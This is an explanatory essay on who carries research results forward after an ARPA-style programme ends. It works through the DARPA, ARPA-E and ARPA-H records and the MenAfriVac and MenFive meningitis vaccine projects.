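# Who carries results forward when a philanthropic research programme ends

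## What a research result needs after its funding stops

An ARPA-style programme is a time-limited set of research projects that one director runs towards a measurable goal. The model comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the US government set up in 1958. Other parts of the US government later built their own versions, including ARPA-E for energy and ARPA-H for health, and charities have done the same in the past few years. One example is Wellcome Leap, a US non-profit that the British health charity Wellcome launched in 2020.

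DARPA is part of the Department of Defense, so it works alongside armed services that have the money to buy what it produces. A charity rarely has such a buyer close by. When its programme ends, it may have produced a working vaccine, screening tool or piece of software that no organisation has a duty to use or develop. The same problem arises in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI. There, the organisations most likely to use the results are the companies that train the most capable models and the government institutes that test them.

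### How a programme runs and why it ends

Arati Prabhakar, a former head of DARPA, writes in *How to Unlock the Potential of the Advanced Research Projects Agency Model* (2021) that most programmes last three to five years. The director of a programme (DARPA's term is "program manager") typically spends six to twelve months designing it around a goal that looks barely feasible. The director then contracts the work out to companies, universities and non-profits, and uses milestones to decide which lines of work should get more money and which should stop. At Wellcome Leap, for instance, a team may get a contract for one year, with the second and third years depending on how the first goes.

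A programme's end date is partly meant to make people hurry. Regina Dugan and Kaigham Gabriel, who ran DARPA before they led Wellcome Leap, calculate in *Changing the Business of Breakthroughs* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) that two weeks without progress use up 1% of a three-year programme. A deadline also helps the funder avoid being tied to its past choices. Once a team has demonstrated a technology, according to *The DARPA Model*, the agency can move into newer areas. If it doesn't move on regularly, researchers who have had money for years press to keep it. Bonvillian and Van Atta, in *ARPA-E and DARPA*, give the example of university computer science. DARPA cut its funding for the field deeply between 2003 and 2008 because its director thought the work was no longer risky enough, and leaders in the field protested. Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon University, in the slides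 *ARPA* (2019), lists "Not Sustaining the Technology" as one element of how such programmes work, along with finding research directions and building a community.

The stop is deliberate, but it disperses the director and the teams at about the moment when an outside organisation might start asking them questions. Prabhakar recommends that the director talk to possible users, investors and regulators from the design stage onward, invite them to reviews and sometimes pay for their trials. On this account, a fully successful programme ends with a convincing demonstration, a community that can continue the work, and decision makers who are ready to fund its use.

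### Sound results that nobody uses

In a handover, a programme passes a result, and responsibility for it, to another organisation. US agencies call this "transition". The adopter is the organisation that puts the result into regular use, whether or not it also pays. The adoption gap is the period between the end of the research and the arrival of an adopter, when the programme has produced something usable but nobody has taken on using, funding and maintaining it.

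In the adoption gap, a result works but isn't taken up. This differs from scientific failure, such as a vaccine that doesn't protect anyone, which leaves nothing to hand over. ARPA-style funders expect a good share of their programmes to fail scientifically. ARPA-H's *Accelerating Program Transition* (2024), a set of slides for prospective contractors, cites a CB Insights survey of why start-ups fail. The most common reason was a lack of follow-on investment, at 45%. Another 32% had no market need for the product, 17% had regulatory trouble, and only 7% had a poor product. The figures sum to more than 100%, so a start-up could evidently have several reasons. The exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight, because these are companies rather than research programmes, and people explaining a failure may find it easier to blame the market than their own invention. The pattern is still hard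 to reconcile with the idea that good technology gets adopted without help.

After its funding stops, a research result needs five things: someone to use it, someone to pay for it, someone with the authority to approve or require it, evidence that its users will accept, and upkeep. An invented example shows how each can be missing on its own. Suppose a charity funds a three-year programme to develop a finger-prick test that a nurse can use to find out, within twenty minutes, whether a feverish child has a bacterial infection and needs antibiotics. The test gives the right answer 95 times in 100 in a trial at four hospitals, and the programme closes, having met its goal.

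Perhaps no one wants to use the test. A nurse in a crowded clinic has five minutes per child and gives antibiotics to be on the safe side, so a twenty-minute wait is too long even if the test is free. *Factors influencing implementation of point-of-care tests for maternal and newborn screening*, a systematic review of 40 studies in poorer countries, lists long turnaround time as a barrier to using real tests in seven of the studies.

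Nurses may be keen to use a new diagnostic test that nobody will pay for. The test costs four dollars, while the antibiotic costs a few cents. The main benefit, slower growth of drug resistance, goes to everyone and so appears in no clinic's budget. Official approval doesn't guarantee payment either. *Time From Authorization by the US Food and Drug Administration to Medicare* (Sexton, Perl and colleagues, 2023) followed 64 devices and diagnostics that the US regulator authorised between 2016 and 2019 and that needed new coverage from Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans. Only 28 (44%) reached even nominal coverage, and the median time was 5.7 years, longer than most ARPA-style programmes last.

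Official bodies can permit the use of a result or require it. A regulator may have to permit the test before anyone can sell it, and a small university team may never have prepared the application. Even a permitted and affordable test can go unused if nurses are still expected to decide by symptoms under the national treatment guideline. A guideline that required a test result before a prescription would create demand very quickly.

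The gap in evidence is easier to overlook, because the programme did produce some evidence. It showed that the test was accurate in four hospitals with trained technicians. A rural doctor wants to know whether the test works on malnourished children when a tired nurse runs it, and a health ministry may care less about accuracy than about whether prescriptions fell and children stayed well. A director who focuses on one measurable goal will tend to collect the evidence that goal requires, and the adopter had no say in setting the goal. The review of maternal and newborn tests also reports worries about accuracy as a reason for hesitation about using them.

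Finally, even after eighteen months without problems, the chemical supplies may run out, half the trained nurses may change jobs, and new batches may not be checked against old ones. *Advances in Point-of-Care Infectious Disease Diagnostics*, a review of such tests, calls regulatory clearance "necessary but not sufficient" and discusses what must continue afterwards: consistent batches, deliveries of control samples, backup suppliers, and repeated checks of staff competence. Supply failures degrade test results in the field, and poor results undermine confidence in the test. Without upkeep, a research result can therefore lose the users it already had.

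ARPA-H now requires every project it funds to answer nearly the same questions: who needs the result, who will adopt it, who will pay and how it will reach people. Its commercialisation staff advise on regulation and on the evidence that insurers want. Upkeep gets less attention, likely in part because ARPA-H mostly has companies in mind, and a company that earns money from a product has its own motive to keep it working. Nobody has that motive to maintain a free tool or a public dataset.

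### What a military buyer and a regulator supply

A procurement customer is a body with the budget and authority to buy a programme's output. It can cover most of the five needs at once, since it uses the output, pays for it, decides whether it is good enough and budgets for its maintenance. It also teaches the researchers what to build. In a letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Getting the Most From New ARPAs* (2024), a former US Director of Defense Research and Engineering describes how this happens at DARPA. Officers take postings at the agency and then return to their service, the services share the cost of projects, and the military often evaluates the prototypes. The former director worries that the newer agencies lack these channels. The US health department doesn't treat most patients and the energy department doesn't sell electricity, so ARPA-H and ARPA-E are separated from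 the hospitals, utilities and households that would have to adopt their results.

A regulator can permit the use of a result, and sometimes require it. It also sets a written standard of proof, so a team knows years ahead what evidence it will need and investors know when a risk has gone. *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA* (Paschkewitz and Patt, 2023) partly attributes venture capital's success in biotechnology to a clear market and to government approval, which settles whether the product works. In hardware and clean energy, where investors had less guidance, venture funding surged in the late 2000s and had collapsed by 2016.

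A foundation normally has no army, hospital network or power grid that could use what its grantees make. It can apply to a regulator, but it can't write the rule that makes a result compulsory, and for a laboratory instrument or a piece of research software there may be no regulator to apply to. A former Google and Xerox PARC executive, in a set of replies to Dugan and Gabriel published as *A New Model for Philanthropy?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), asks what will take the place of Defense Department procurement for everyone else. The executive suggests a purchase commitment, a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it, such as the US government's order for hundreds of millions of COVID-19 vaccine doses. A foundation could in principle make such a promise, but it would need to set aside money on the scale of a market rather than a research programme.

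Prabhakar objects that a military buyer isn't the only route, which seems right. The internet, miniature GPS receivers and several waves of AI came out of DARPA, and none of them made its mark through Pentagon procurement. A director can look instead to companies, policy makers or a civilian agency. But Bonvillian and Van Atta point out that DARPA helped even its commercial successes by buying early. When research it had funded at Stanford University produced computer workstations, the agency also paid for its chip designers to acquire them, which gave the young firms a first customer before they had a market.

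### What the people who run programmes say

In a job description, Speculative Technologies, a non-profit that runs ARPA-style programmes, calls transition, the handover of results to users, "a key weakness of the ARPA model" outside a few fields such as healthcare. It gives many causes, but the main theme is "building something that nobody wants". Small design choices early in a project decide whether a technology will fit a user's existing equipment, and researchers make those choices before they have met the user. Large organisations also need time to get used to an unfamiliar technology, and they often want specific proof that an outsider couldn't have guessed they would need. The person hired would spend their days finding out who would care about each programme's result, because many directors arrive without that skill and the non-profit's leader had no time to do it for them.

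If this diagnosis is correct, the adoption gap often opens in a programme's first year, though it only becomes visible in the last. Speculative Technologies argues, in effect, that a firm can be fully convinced by a technology and still have no place for it. Dugan and Gabriel are more hopeful, arguing that a demonstration at a sufficiently convincing scale "is what changes minds". They name four lasting attributes of the DARPA model (a testable goal, a network of teams, a strong director and a deadline), but do not include a plan for who takes the result. The modest evidence available favours Speculative Technologies' view. When the US Congress's audit office examined ten DARPA programmes, it ranked demand for the technology among the most important factors in successful handovers, and that demand was generally visible at the start.

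The exception for healthcare looks only partly justified. A medical team learns early on who must approve its product and what proof they will want, but the Medicare figures suggest that it can count much less on finding someone to pay for it.

Paschkewitz and Patt, both former DARPA programme directors, take the criticism furthest, arguing that the United States doesn't need more ARPAs, public or philanthropic. In their view, the country's real advantage is its ability to adopt and spread inventions, and badly aligned incentives among universities, investors and companies hold that ability back. Even if they are right about the bottleneck, new programmes are not necessarily a mistake, since a programme that plans its handover well is itself a way to spread an invention. There is little evidence on how often programmes manage this.

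### Choosing cases from a lopsided record

The following sections include cases whose handover was well documented and cases that isolate the effect of one missing ingredient. Several are therefore not privately funded ARPA-style programmes. DARPA and Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, spend public money. Avahan, an HIV-prevention programme in India, had a private funder but delivered services rather than research. Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models, came from a government institute.

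Successful handovers are better documented than failed ones, and the people who describe them often had a stake in them. *The impacts of donor transitions on health systems in middle-income countries* reviewed what happened when aid donors withdrew. It drew mostly on publications without formal peer review, many of them written by the donors, and most were about two large funds. *The Avahan Transition* (2016) notes that projects too often end abruptly when the donor's money stops, that planned handovers are relatively rare, and that few studies measure how well they went.

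DARPA's own record is also patchy. The US audit office, GAO, could not reliably report in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) how many of 150 completed programmes had led to a handover, because DARPA defined and tracked handovers inconsistently. Russell, who spent eleven years at such agencies, concludes in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (2023) that there are too few observations to know what makes the model work.

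When a programme closes without an adopter, it tends to leave a final report, but the team moves on to other jobs and nobody is paid to write up what went wrong. The documented cases can show in some detail who took on a result, who paid and what had to be ready beforehand. Because failures are less likely to be documented, the success rate among these cases would almost certainly overstate the next programme's chance of finding an adopter.

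## DARPA: a funder with a customer next door

DARPA's best-known handover was the stealth aircraft, which its customer, the Air Force, at first didn't want. Cheney and Van Atta recount the handover in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*. By the summer of 1975, Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs for a plane that radar could barely detect. DARPA's director, George Heilmeier, refused to proceed with a flight demonstration unless the Air Force backed it. The Air Force saw little value in the idea. It assumed that a stealthy plane would perform badly in other ways, and it had competing projects, above all the fighter that became the F-16. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's head of research, eventually agreed with the Air Force's chief of staff that the Air Force would support the project provided that none of the money came out of its existing programmes.

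The prototypes flew successfully in 1977. The Air Force then skipped the usual development stage, received its first F-117A in 1981 and had deployed 59 by 1990. A very rich foundation might have paid for the prototypes, but it couldn't have ordered the 59 aircraft. It also wouldn't have had anyone like Currie, a senior official in the department that included both DARPA and the reluctant Air Force.

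### Routes into the armed services

The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), which DARPA commissioned, sorted the products the agency handed over in the 1990s by who paid for the work after DARPA stopped. About 60% went straight to the offices that buy equipment for the armed services, and those offices paid to build them into working systems. For another 30%, a company paid for development itself and then sold the result to the military. The remaining 10% went to a military research laboratory for further work.

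The institute rated the products that came through companies as having the most impact on average, and these products were closer to finished when they left DARPA. A charity could copy this route more easily than the other two. But the companies invested because they expected to sell to the military, and sometimes to civilian customers as well. A charity that hopes a company will take over its result still has to work out who the company's customers would be.

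Some handovers needed an order from senior officials. Bonvillian and Van Atta report that DARPA gave up its early missile-defence programme only when the Pentagon's head of research told it to pass the work to the Army. Staff moved to the Army with the programme, so the people who understood the technology stayed with it. The services wouldn't develop the Predator and Global Hawk drones further after DARPA had done its part, so the Pentagon got them to combat units through a separate demonstration programme it had created in 1993. In effect, DARPA's own department provided bridge funding, which is money that supports a result between the end of its research programme and its adoption.

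Even inside the Pentagon, DARPA sometimes had no one to hand its results to. It built large arrays of seismic sensors to detect Soviet nuclear tests, a presidential priority, and then ran them for decades because nobody could identify a suitable agency to take them over. DARPA isn't supposed to look after finished systems. *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* (Windham, 2019) explains that other parts of the Defense Department maintain and improve the equipment the military already has.

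### The gap between two budgets

The US defence budget divides research and development into numbered categories. Basic research is 6.1, applied research is 6.2 and advanced technology development, which includes experiments, is 6.3. Prototypes that compete to become real equipment generally come under 6.4. The Congressional Research Service (2018) found that nearly all of DARPA's budget, about $3.4 billion in 2019, fell into the first three categories.

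Acquisition Talk's *Where should DARPA focus its innovation?*, a blog post on defence purchasing, points out that the step from 6.3 to 6.4 usually involves a change of organisation. The research money belongs to DARPA or a laboratory, and the next tranche belongs to an office responsible for a particular ship, aircraft or vehicle, which must have requested it in advance. The Pentagon prepares its budgets about two years ahead, so the director of a three-year programme would ideally have a buyer requesting money by the end of the first year, when there may be little to show.

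The two sides also disagree about how finished a technology should be. GAO found that buyers may want more maturity than researchers are willing to pay for, and many military customers told the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies that DARPA tends to stop too early. Nearly 90% of the products that reached the military in the 1990s had at least gone through a prototype demonstration in realistic conditions. This fits the customers' complaint. However, the institute couldn't tell how much maturity had helped, because it didn't know how mature the failures had been.

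In practice the director has to close the gap by persuasion. In a question-and-answer session for would-be contractors, DARPA (2024) described this as finding the office that might buy the technology, then lining up its formal requirements, its money and the people who would operate the result. The speaker expected only one or two programmes to complete the whole process, and said the agency was trying to arrange handovers centrally through talks between its director and the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Handovers evidently remain difficult for DARPA, even after more than sixty years with a potential customer in the same department.

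### When directors needed a customer's signature

For most of the 2000s DARPA expected its programme directors to find a customer early by winning support from one of the armed services. A project without that support risked losing its funding. Parker, in *At the age of 50, it's time for DARPA to rethink its future*, written just after the agency's anniversary in 2008, explains that DARPA was responding to complaints from Pentagon officials that handovers took too long or never happened. The ideal was a memorandum of agreement, which Parker calls a "quasi-legal document", setting out how the technology would pass to a formal military programme if the research succeeded.

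The period matches the tenure of Tony Tether, who ran DARPA from 2001 to 2009. He described handover as "a contact sport" because it depends on personal contact between the developers and the eventual users. In the DARPA interview *Dr. Tony Tether*, he recalls moving control of funds from the agency's separate offices to the director's office. That would have made a threat to withdraw money from a project without a customer more credible.

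The case for the rule is that both sides have to talk before they sign, when they might otherwise talk too late. GAO's *Best Practices* (2006) described similar agreements at large companies. At Motorola, a laboratory agreed with a product division on what it would deliver, and the division could withdraw if the technology missed the specified performance. 3M also used its agreements to check whether the division could afford to adopt and manufacture the technology. Under some of these agreements, the laboratory lent key staff to the division for a while. A research team that has to answer such questions at the start is less likely to build something that nobody can use.

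Critics objected that the rule would push DARPA towards modest projects. A service can most easily promise to adopt a slightly better version of something it already uses, and may be unable to judge an idea that would change how it fights. Parker reports complaints that DARPA was sacrificing long-term pioneering research for near-term handovers, and Aviation Week's *Darpa Loses Longest-Serving Director* reported the same criticism when Tether left.

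The objection looks right in the ordinary case, where nobody senior steps in. Stealth is an apparent counterexample, because Heilmeier made Air Force backing a condition of the project in the 1970s and the result was about as radical as military technology gets. But the Air Force agreed only after Currie intervened and protected its budget. Bonvillian and Van Atta list unmanned aircraft, precision strike and night vision as other technologies that DARPA helped to push through even though the services showed no interest or openly objected. Several of these might have ended early if each director had needed to find a willing signatory alone.

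The Pentagon's other technology programmes give a further reason to be careful about using handovers as a target. In 2013 GAO looked at programmes whose purpose is to move technology into use. These programmes, which worked mostly with fairly mature technology, reported an average success rate of over 70%. An agency can raise its rate considerably by choosing work that is nearly finished. A fair test of the signature rule would compare the value of programmes that began with an agreement and those that began without one, but DARPA's records are too inconsistent for that.

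DARPA still uses signed agreements. In May 2024 it announced a binding one with US Cyber Command that covers a stream of software projects and sets out roles, joint governance and budgeting goals. A foundation would have difficulty finding a signatory whose promise means much. Cyber Command has a budget and a mission it must carry out, while a company or a health ministry can sign a letter of interest without committing anything and then never act on it.

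### How often DARPA's results reach the military

The Potomac Institute tried to count the DARPA products that reached the armed services in the agency's first forty years. Its researchers found at least 124 unclassified ones, including about 50 from the 1990s, using more than 25 documents, DARPA's records and interviews. (The study gives the forty-year average as 1.6 a year, but 124 products over forty years is about three a year.) They couldn't calculate a success rate because nobody knew how many programmes DARPA had started in the same period.

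The researchers traced the 18 programmes that DARPA began in the 1991 budget year and found that 12 of them, or 67%, had handed something over. Industry data suggested that a company could expect to bring 18 to 25% of comparable projects to market, so the institute called DARPA's performance impressive.

The institute gives several reasons to discount the figure. Nine of the 18 programmes were either industry consortia or projects meant mainly to insert a technology into military equipment, and 78% of these succeeded, compared with 56% of the others. The successful products from 1991 also had less impact on average than those of the decade as a whole, which suggests that DARPA was taking smaller risks that year. The definition was also generous, since it counted any product that a major development programme had adopted, even if no soldier had used it yet.

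Some of the errors make the count too low. When the researchers examined 1991 closely, they found twice as many handovers as their earlier list for the decade had contained. Directors leave after a few years, companies don't always credit DARPA for what they sell, and the count excluded classified projects, so the true total is probably well above 124. The 67% figure describes one rather unusual year under a lenient definition, and it would be unwise to apply it to DARPA in general.

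No later audit has produced a better rate. GAO couldn't establish one in its 2015 audit, but it found that DARPA treated handover as a secondary priority and didn't regularly check directors' plans for it. Inconsistent definitions of handover hindered the auditors. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) gives the example of a project to keep barnacles and algae off ships' hulls, which DARPA counted as handed over because the work had gone on to further development, while GAO didn't because the money for that work had since stopped.

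In its sample of ten DARPA programmes, GAO linked success to demand for the technology and DARPA's lasting interest in the field. Working with likely adopters and meeting clearly defined technical goals also helped, though these became apparent only once a programme was under way. Ten cases are too few to establish how much each factor matters. GAO recommended that DARPA assess handover plans at its regular reviews, train directors more and publish more technical data. By 2018 it had closed all three recommendations as not implemented. The Defense Department said that DARPA's director already took part in discussions about handover and that training should fit each programme's needs.

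This reflects a disagreement about what DARPA is for. According to Inside Defense, GAO saw handover as a "natural extension of innovation" and thought that DARPA didn't fully accept this. DARPA has some reason to be reluctant, since an agency that waits for someone to take up every result will start fewer new projects. But it can work this way partly because the military, its contractors and a large technology industry may pick up what it leaves behind. A charity that did the same would be taking a much greater risk.

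### HACMS: the proof held, and then someone had to maintain it

Between 2012 and 2017 DARPA ran High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme to make vehicles much harder to hack. It relied on formal verification, in which engineers specify mathematically what software must do and then construct a computer-checked proof that the code does it. Such a proof covers every possible input, as long as its assumptions hold, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of them.

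One of the main components was seL4, a kernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. DARPA could build on work by researchers at NICTA, an Australian public research centre, who had already proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code matched its specification. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) puts the effort at about 20 person-years. The proof ruled out whole classes of common bugs, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that the kernel could keep programs from interfering with one another. All of these proofs assumed that the processor worked correctly, and the original one also assumed that some low-level code was correct.

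The HACMS teams applied these methods first to a small quadcopter and then to Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Verifying all of the helicopter's software would have taken far too long, so they used seL4 to divide it into compartments that would contain a break-in, and concentrated their proofs on the most important parts. A red team of professional hackers working for the programme then attacked it. Kevin Hartnett's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Quanta Magazine, 2016) reports that the hackers began with access to part of the helicopter's computer system and failed to take over the rest in six weeks. One team's failure over six weeks doesn't prove that an attack is impossible, and the proofs offered no protection against radio jamming or faulty hardware. Still, the hackers started with access that a real enemy would have had to gain first.

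The test didn't make verified software a standard requirement for military vehicles, even though it was very convincing and the buyer was in the same department as DARPA. Companies accounted for much of the later use of seL4. HENSOLDT Cyber, a German security firm, built an operating system on it, and the Chinese carmaker NIO used it in software for its cars.

Maintaining seL4 is unusually demanding. When developers change the code, they may have to repair the proof too, and supporting a new type of processor can take months of further proof work. In 2020 the kernel's developers and several companies created the seL4 Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and collects fees from its members. The following year CSIRO, the Australian science agency that had absorbed NICTA, stopped supporting the research group. The group continued at the University of New South Wales, while some of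 the leading proof engineers founded Proofcraft, a small company that maintains and extends the proofs. DARPA has since paid for more research that uses seL4, but the foundation, the university and Proofcraft are responsible for the kernel. ARIA later cited HACMS as a precedent for Safeguarded AI, and it is a good precedent technically.

### ARPA-E and ARPA-H: the model without the customer

ARPA-E, which Congress authorised in 2007 and first funded in 2009, is modelled on DARPA but has no equivalent of the armed services to buy the technology it funds. Developers of a better battery have to persuade carmakers or electricity companies to buy it, and those companies already have suppliers and can wait for the price to fall.

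ARPA-E tried to make up for the lack of a built-in customer by advising its teams. Its "technology-to-market" staff work alongside the programme directors and help each team study potential customers, plan manufacturing and meet investors. Teams have to set aside part of their award for this work. These advisers help shape projects much as an attentive military customer would, but they can't place an order.

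In *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the US National Academies found that about a quarter of the supported teams or technologies had received follow-on funding, roughly half had published in peer-reviewed journals, and about 13% had obtained patents. The reviewers saw no sign that the agency was failing and thought it too early to expect it to have transformed the energy system. This is fair, because new energy technologies often take decades to spread. Follow-on funding is only a sign that someone else finds a technology promising, and it can run out before there is a product.

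*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that won awards in the agency's first round with other clean-technology start-ups. The award winners produced patents at about twice the rate of the others, but had no clear advantage in raising venture capital, surviving, or reaching a sale or stock-market listing. With only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and these firms were looking for money while investors were abandoning clean energy. ARPA-E probably helped them invent more but couldn't do much about the shortage of customers. The agency seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it later created the SCALEUP programme to pay for larger versions of technologies it had already funded.

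ARPA-H's parent department contains the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical products, and the agency that runs Medicare, but neither buys new technology for its own use as an air force does. The FDA has to judge an ARPA-H product by the same standards as any other. Medicare mostly pays for care that doctors and hospitals have chosen to give, and it can take years to cover a new device, as the study by Sexton and colleagues showed. The veterans' and military health systems do treat patients and buy equipment for their own hospitals, but they belong to other departments. To reach most American patients, an ARPA-H team has to persuade many separate hospitals and insurers, or find a company willing to spend years doing so.

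## Two vaccines whose manufacturers and buyers were arranged in advance

ARPA-E and ARPA-H fund a technology and help its developers look for customers. Two global health efforts, both partly funded by the Gates Foundation, worked in roughly the opposite order. Before the vaccines were ready for use in poor countries, their organisers had settled what each could cost, how to attract a manufacturer and who was likely to pay. Neither effort was an ARPA-style programme, since the Meningitis Vaccine Project spent more than a decade on one vaccine and the purchase commitment for pneumococcal vaccines paid for doses rather than research.

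### A price before there was a vaccine

Epidemics of meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain, have long swept through the "meningitis belt", 26 African countries between Senegal and Ethiopia. Group A meningococcus, one of about a dozen types of the same bacterium, used to cause most of them. The epidemic of 1996–97 brought more than 180,000 reported cases. The vaccines available then didn't protect children under two and gave older people no lasting protection. Drug companies were developing better ones, called conjugate vaccines, which attach sugar from the bacterium's coat to a protein so that the immune system responds more strongly. *Challenges and Opportunities While Developing a Group A Meningococcal Conjugate Vaccine* (Kulkarni, Socquet and colleagues, 2015) explains that the companies were making these vaccines for Britain and other rich markets, and that none planned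 one against group A for Africa.

African health ministers asked the World Health Organization (WHO) for help. In 2001 the Gates Foundation granted $70 million for the Meningitis Vaccine Project, a partnership between WHO and PATH, a Seattle non-profit. *A Vaccine Meets Its Promise* (Sambo, Chan and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's single goal as developing, licensing and introducing a group A vaccine. Because the goal included introduction, a licensed vaccine that nobody used would have counted as a failure.

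The project's staff began by asking African health officials what they could use. The officials wanted a safe and effective vaccine for less than 50 cents a dose, report Tiffay, Jodar and colleagues (2015), in *The Evolution of the Meningitis Vaccine Project*. A WHO review had already identified price as the main obstacle to introducing new vaccines in Africa. (Most of the detailed accounts of the project come from people who worked on it, so they may be kinder to it than an outsider would be.)

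Cost and speed also influenced the vaccine's design. The team considered covering group C, which would have made development more expensive, and then group W, after an outbreak in Burkina Faso in 2001–02. It decided to cover only group A, which caused about 85% of meningitis cases in the region, with a single dose for people aged 1 to 29.

The staff expected a large drug company to take the project's money, develop the vaccine and sell it at an agreed price. Two multinationals made proposals in 2001. They wanted large upfront investments and about $2 a dose, and considerably more per dose if countries bought fewer than 25 million doses a year. When the project pressed for a lower price, the companies found the deal unacceptable, partly because it would compete with other products they were developing. The talks had failed by mid-2002.

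Donors could in principle have paid the difference. The 217 million doses that countries used by the end of 2014 would have cost almost $350 million more than they did at 40 cents each, the price the project eventually obtained. That is about five times the Gates grant.

### Teaching the Serum Institute to make it

The project decided to collect the necessary technology itself and hand it to a manufacturer in a poorer country. It needed the group A sugar, a carrier protein and a chemical method for joining the two. SynCo Bio Partners, a Dutch company, agreed to supply the sugar and teach the manufacturer to make it. After examining five manufacturers, the project chose the Serum Institute of India, a private company that already sold several vaccines to United Nations agencies and could supply the protein.

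The joining method was the hardest part to obtain. A European biotechnology company agreed to provide one, worked with the project for almost a year and then withdrew. In October 2003 the project turned to the FDA, whose scientists had developed another method, and licensed that method at negligible cost. A team from the Serum Institute visited the FDA's laboratories that December to learn it. The method still worked only at laboratory scale, so the Serum Institute had to develop it for factory production. The change of partner delayed the project by a year.

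The Serum Institute had little experience with conjugate vaccines, so a licence and a written description would hardly have been enough. The project gave it regular access to consultants on fermentation, manufacturing and quality control. Staff from India's national vaccine-testing laboratory travelled to Britain for training. The people who understood the technology were still being paid when the manufacturer ran into trouble, which wouldn't normally happen after a three-year programme had closed.

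PATH's contract with the Serum Institute covered about 250 million doses, at 25 million a year. It set a price of 40 cents a dose for public buyers and gave the meningitis belt priority for the first supplies. During the two years it took to negotiate the contract, the two sides continued development as though they had already signed it.

The Serum Institute took on fairly little of the financial risk. It received $6.25 million for its development work, and the project paid about $37 million for clinical trials and $3 million for regulatory work. The company spent $7.4 million of its own on manufacturing facilities. Kulkarni and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, write that it didn't expect a robust return at this price. It mainly wanted to learn how to make conjugate vaccines, which would help it develop other products. A company that values the know-how more than the first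 product may be a good choice for a charity looking for a manufacturer.

The choice of an Indian manufacturer attracted criticism, including the fear that Africa would get "a poor vaccine for the poor". The project responded by committing to European and WHO standards. WHO was reviewing India's regulator at the time, so Health Canada helped the regulator assess the application. The inspection in 2009 found a problem caused by the handover. The clinical trials had used sugar made in the Netherlands, but the commercial vaccine would use sugar made in India. Laboratory tests found no difference between the two, but the regulator asked for new animal tests and another clinical trial. It licensed the vaccine in December 2009 only for use in Africa while the trial was pending. WHO prequalified the vaccine, by then named MenAfriVac, in June 2010, which allowed United Nations agencies to buy it.

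### Who paid for the vaccinations

Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger started mass campaigns in December 2010 and vaccinated almost 20 million people by the end of the month. Djingarey, Diomandé and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction and Rollout of a New Group A Meningococcal Conjugate Vaccine*, estimate that each vaccination cost $1.40, including syringes, infrastructure and running the campaign. The vaccine's agreed price of 40 cents was less than a third of that.

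Much of the money came from Gavi, an alliance of governments, charities, United Nations agencies and companies that pays for vaccines in poor countries. It approved $29.5 million for the first three countries. The plan for 2011 to 2014 came to $253 million, of which the vaccinating countries were to provide $63.8 million. When deciding which countries should go first, WHO also considered whether a country had committed to paying half of its campaign's operating costs. Outside funders still paid most of the $9.4 million cost in Mali, according to *Meningococcal vaccine introduction in Mali through mass campaigns*.

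Money for expansion wasn't assured, even though the vaccine was very cheap, licensed and successfully launched. Six months after the launch, a news item in *Regions* (2011) put the funding gap for reaching the rest of the belt at $475 million. Gavi had contributed $100 million towards campaigns in three more countries. Demand also passed 50 million doses a year, twice the contracted supply. WHO ranked countries by their risk of epidemics, negotiated the order of campaigns with them and coordinated the plans with the Serum Institute. By the end of 2014, 15 countries had vaccinated 217 million people. Official counts put coverage at almost 98%, but household surveys found only about 70% in northern Nigeria and 74% in northern Cameroon.

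Group A meningitis then disappeared from the region. Bita Fouda, Wiysonge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the epidemiology of meningitis and the impact of epidemic response*, report no cases in the belt since 2017. The last group A epidemic was in 2014 in Guinea, which hadn't yet held its vaccination campaign and cancelled it that year because of Ebola. The researchers also credit the vaccine with a 68% fall in all suspected meningitis cases. That figure is hard to interpret, because they compare the periods before and after 2010 but describe data only from January 2011 onwards. The disappearance of group A is much stronger evidence, because group A had caused 80 to 85% of epidemics.

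A mass campaign doesn't protect children born after it, so keeping up protection mostly means adding the vaccine to routine immunisation. The project stayed open long enough to prepare for this by running studies in infants, and WHO's advisers approved a routine schedule in October 2014. *Documenting the Results of a Successful Partnership* (Okwo-Bele, LaForce and colleagues, 2015) records that the project closed on 31 December 2014. Responsibility then lay with health ministries, which receive help from Gavi but have to pay part of the cost of their vaccines.

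The countries have been slow to introduce routine vaccination. As of about 2023, Gavi counted 11 that had not yet done so, nine of which had held their campaigns more than five years earlier. Gavi warned that further delay could bring back large group A epidemics. The absence of cases since 2017 suggests that the campaigns have given lasting protection so far, but the number of unvaccinated children grows every year.

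### The five-strain successor

Groups C and W now cause most of the belt's meningitis epidemics. The Serum Institute, which had learned to make conjugate vaccines through the meningitis project, developed MenFive, which covers groups A, C, W, X and Y. Gavi's board conditionally approved support for vaccines of this kind in 2018, according to *Modelling of strategies for the introduction and routine use*, and WHO prequalified MenFive in July 2023. MenAfriVac had the same manufacturer, main funder and regulatory route.

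Nigeria and Niger used the new vaccine against outbreaks in 2024. *New vaccine to stop deadly meningitis epidemics confirmed to be safe* (Geddes, 2026) reports 11 serious adverse events among more than 4.8 million people vaccinated. *Effectiveness of NmCV-5 vaccine against meningococcal meningitis in an outbreak setting* (Cooper, Djedanem and Nasser, 2026) compared 17 patients in Niger with 68 similar people from the same communities and estimated that the vaccine was 92% effective. The estimate is uncertain because there were so few patients (the 95% confidence interval is 72 to 98%), but even 72% would be useful in an epidemic. PATH has also stayed involved. In Gavi's *Breaking the taboo on including pregnant women in vaccine clinical trials* (July 2026), it described a new study of the vaccine in pregnant and breastfeeding women.

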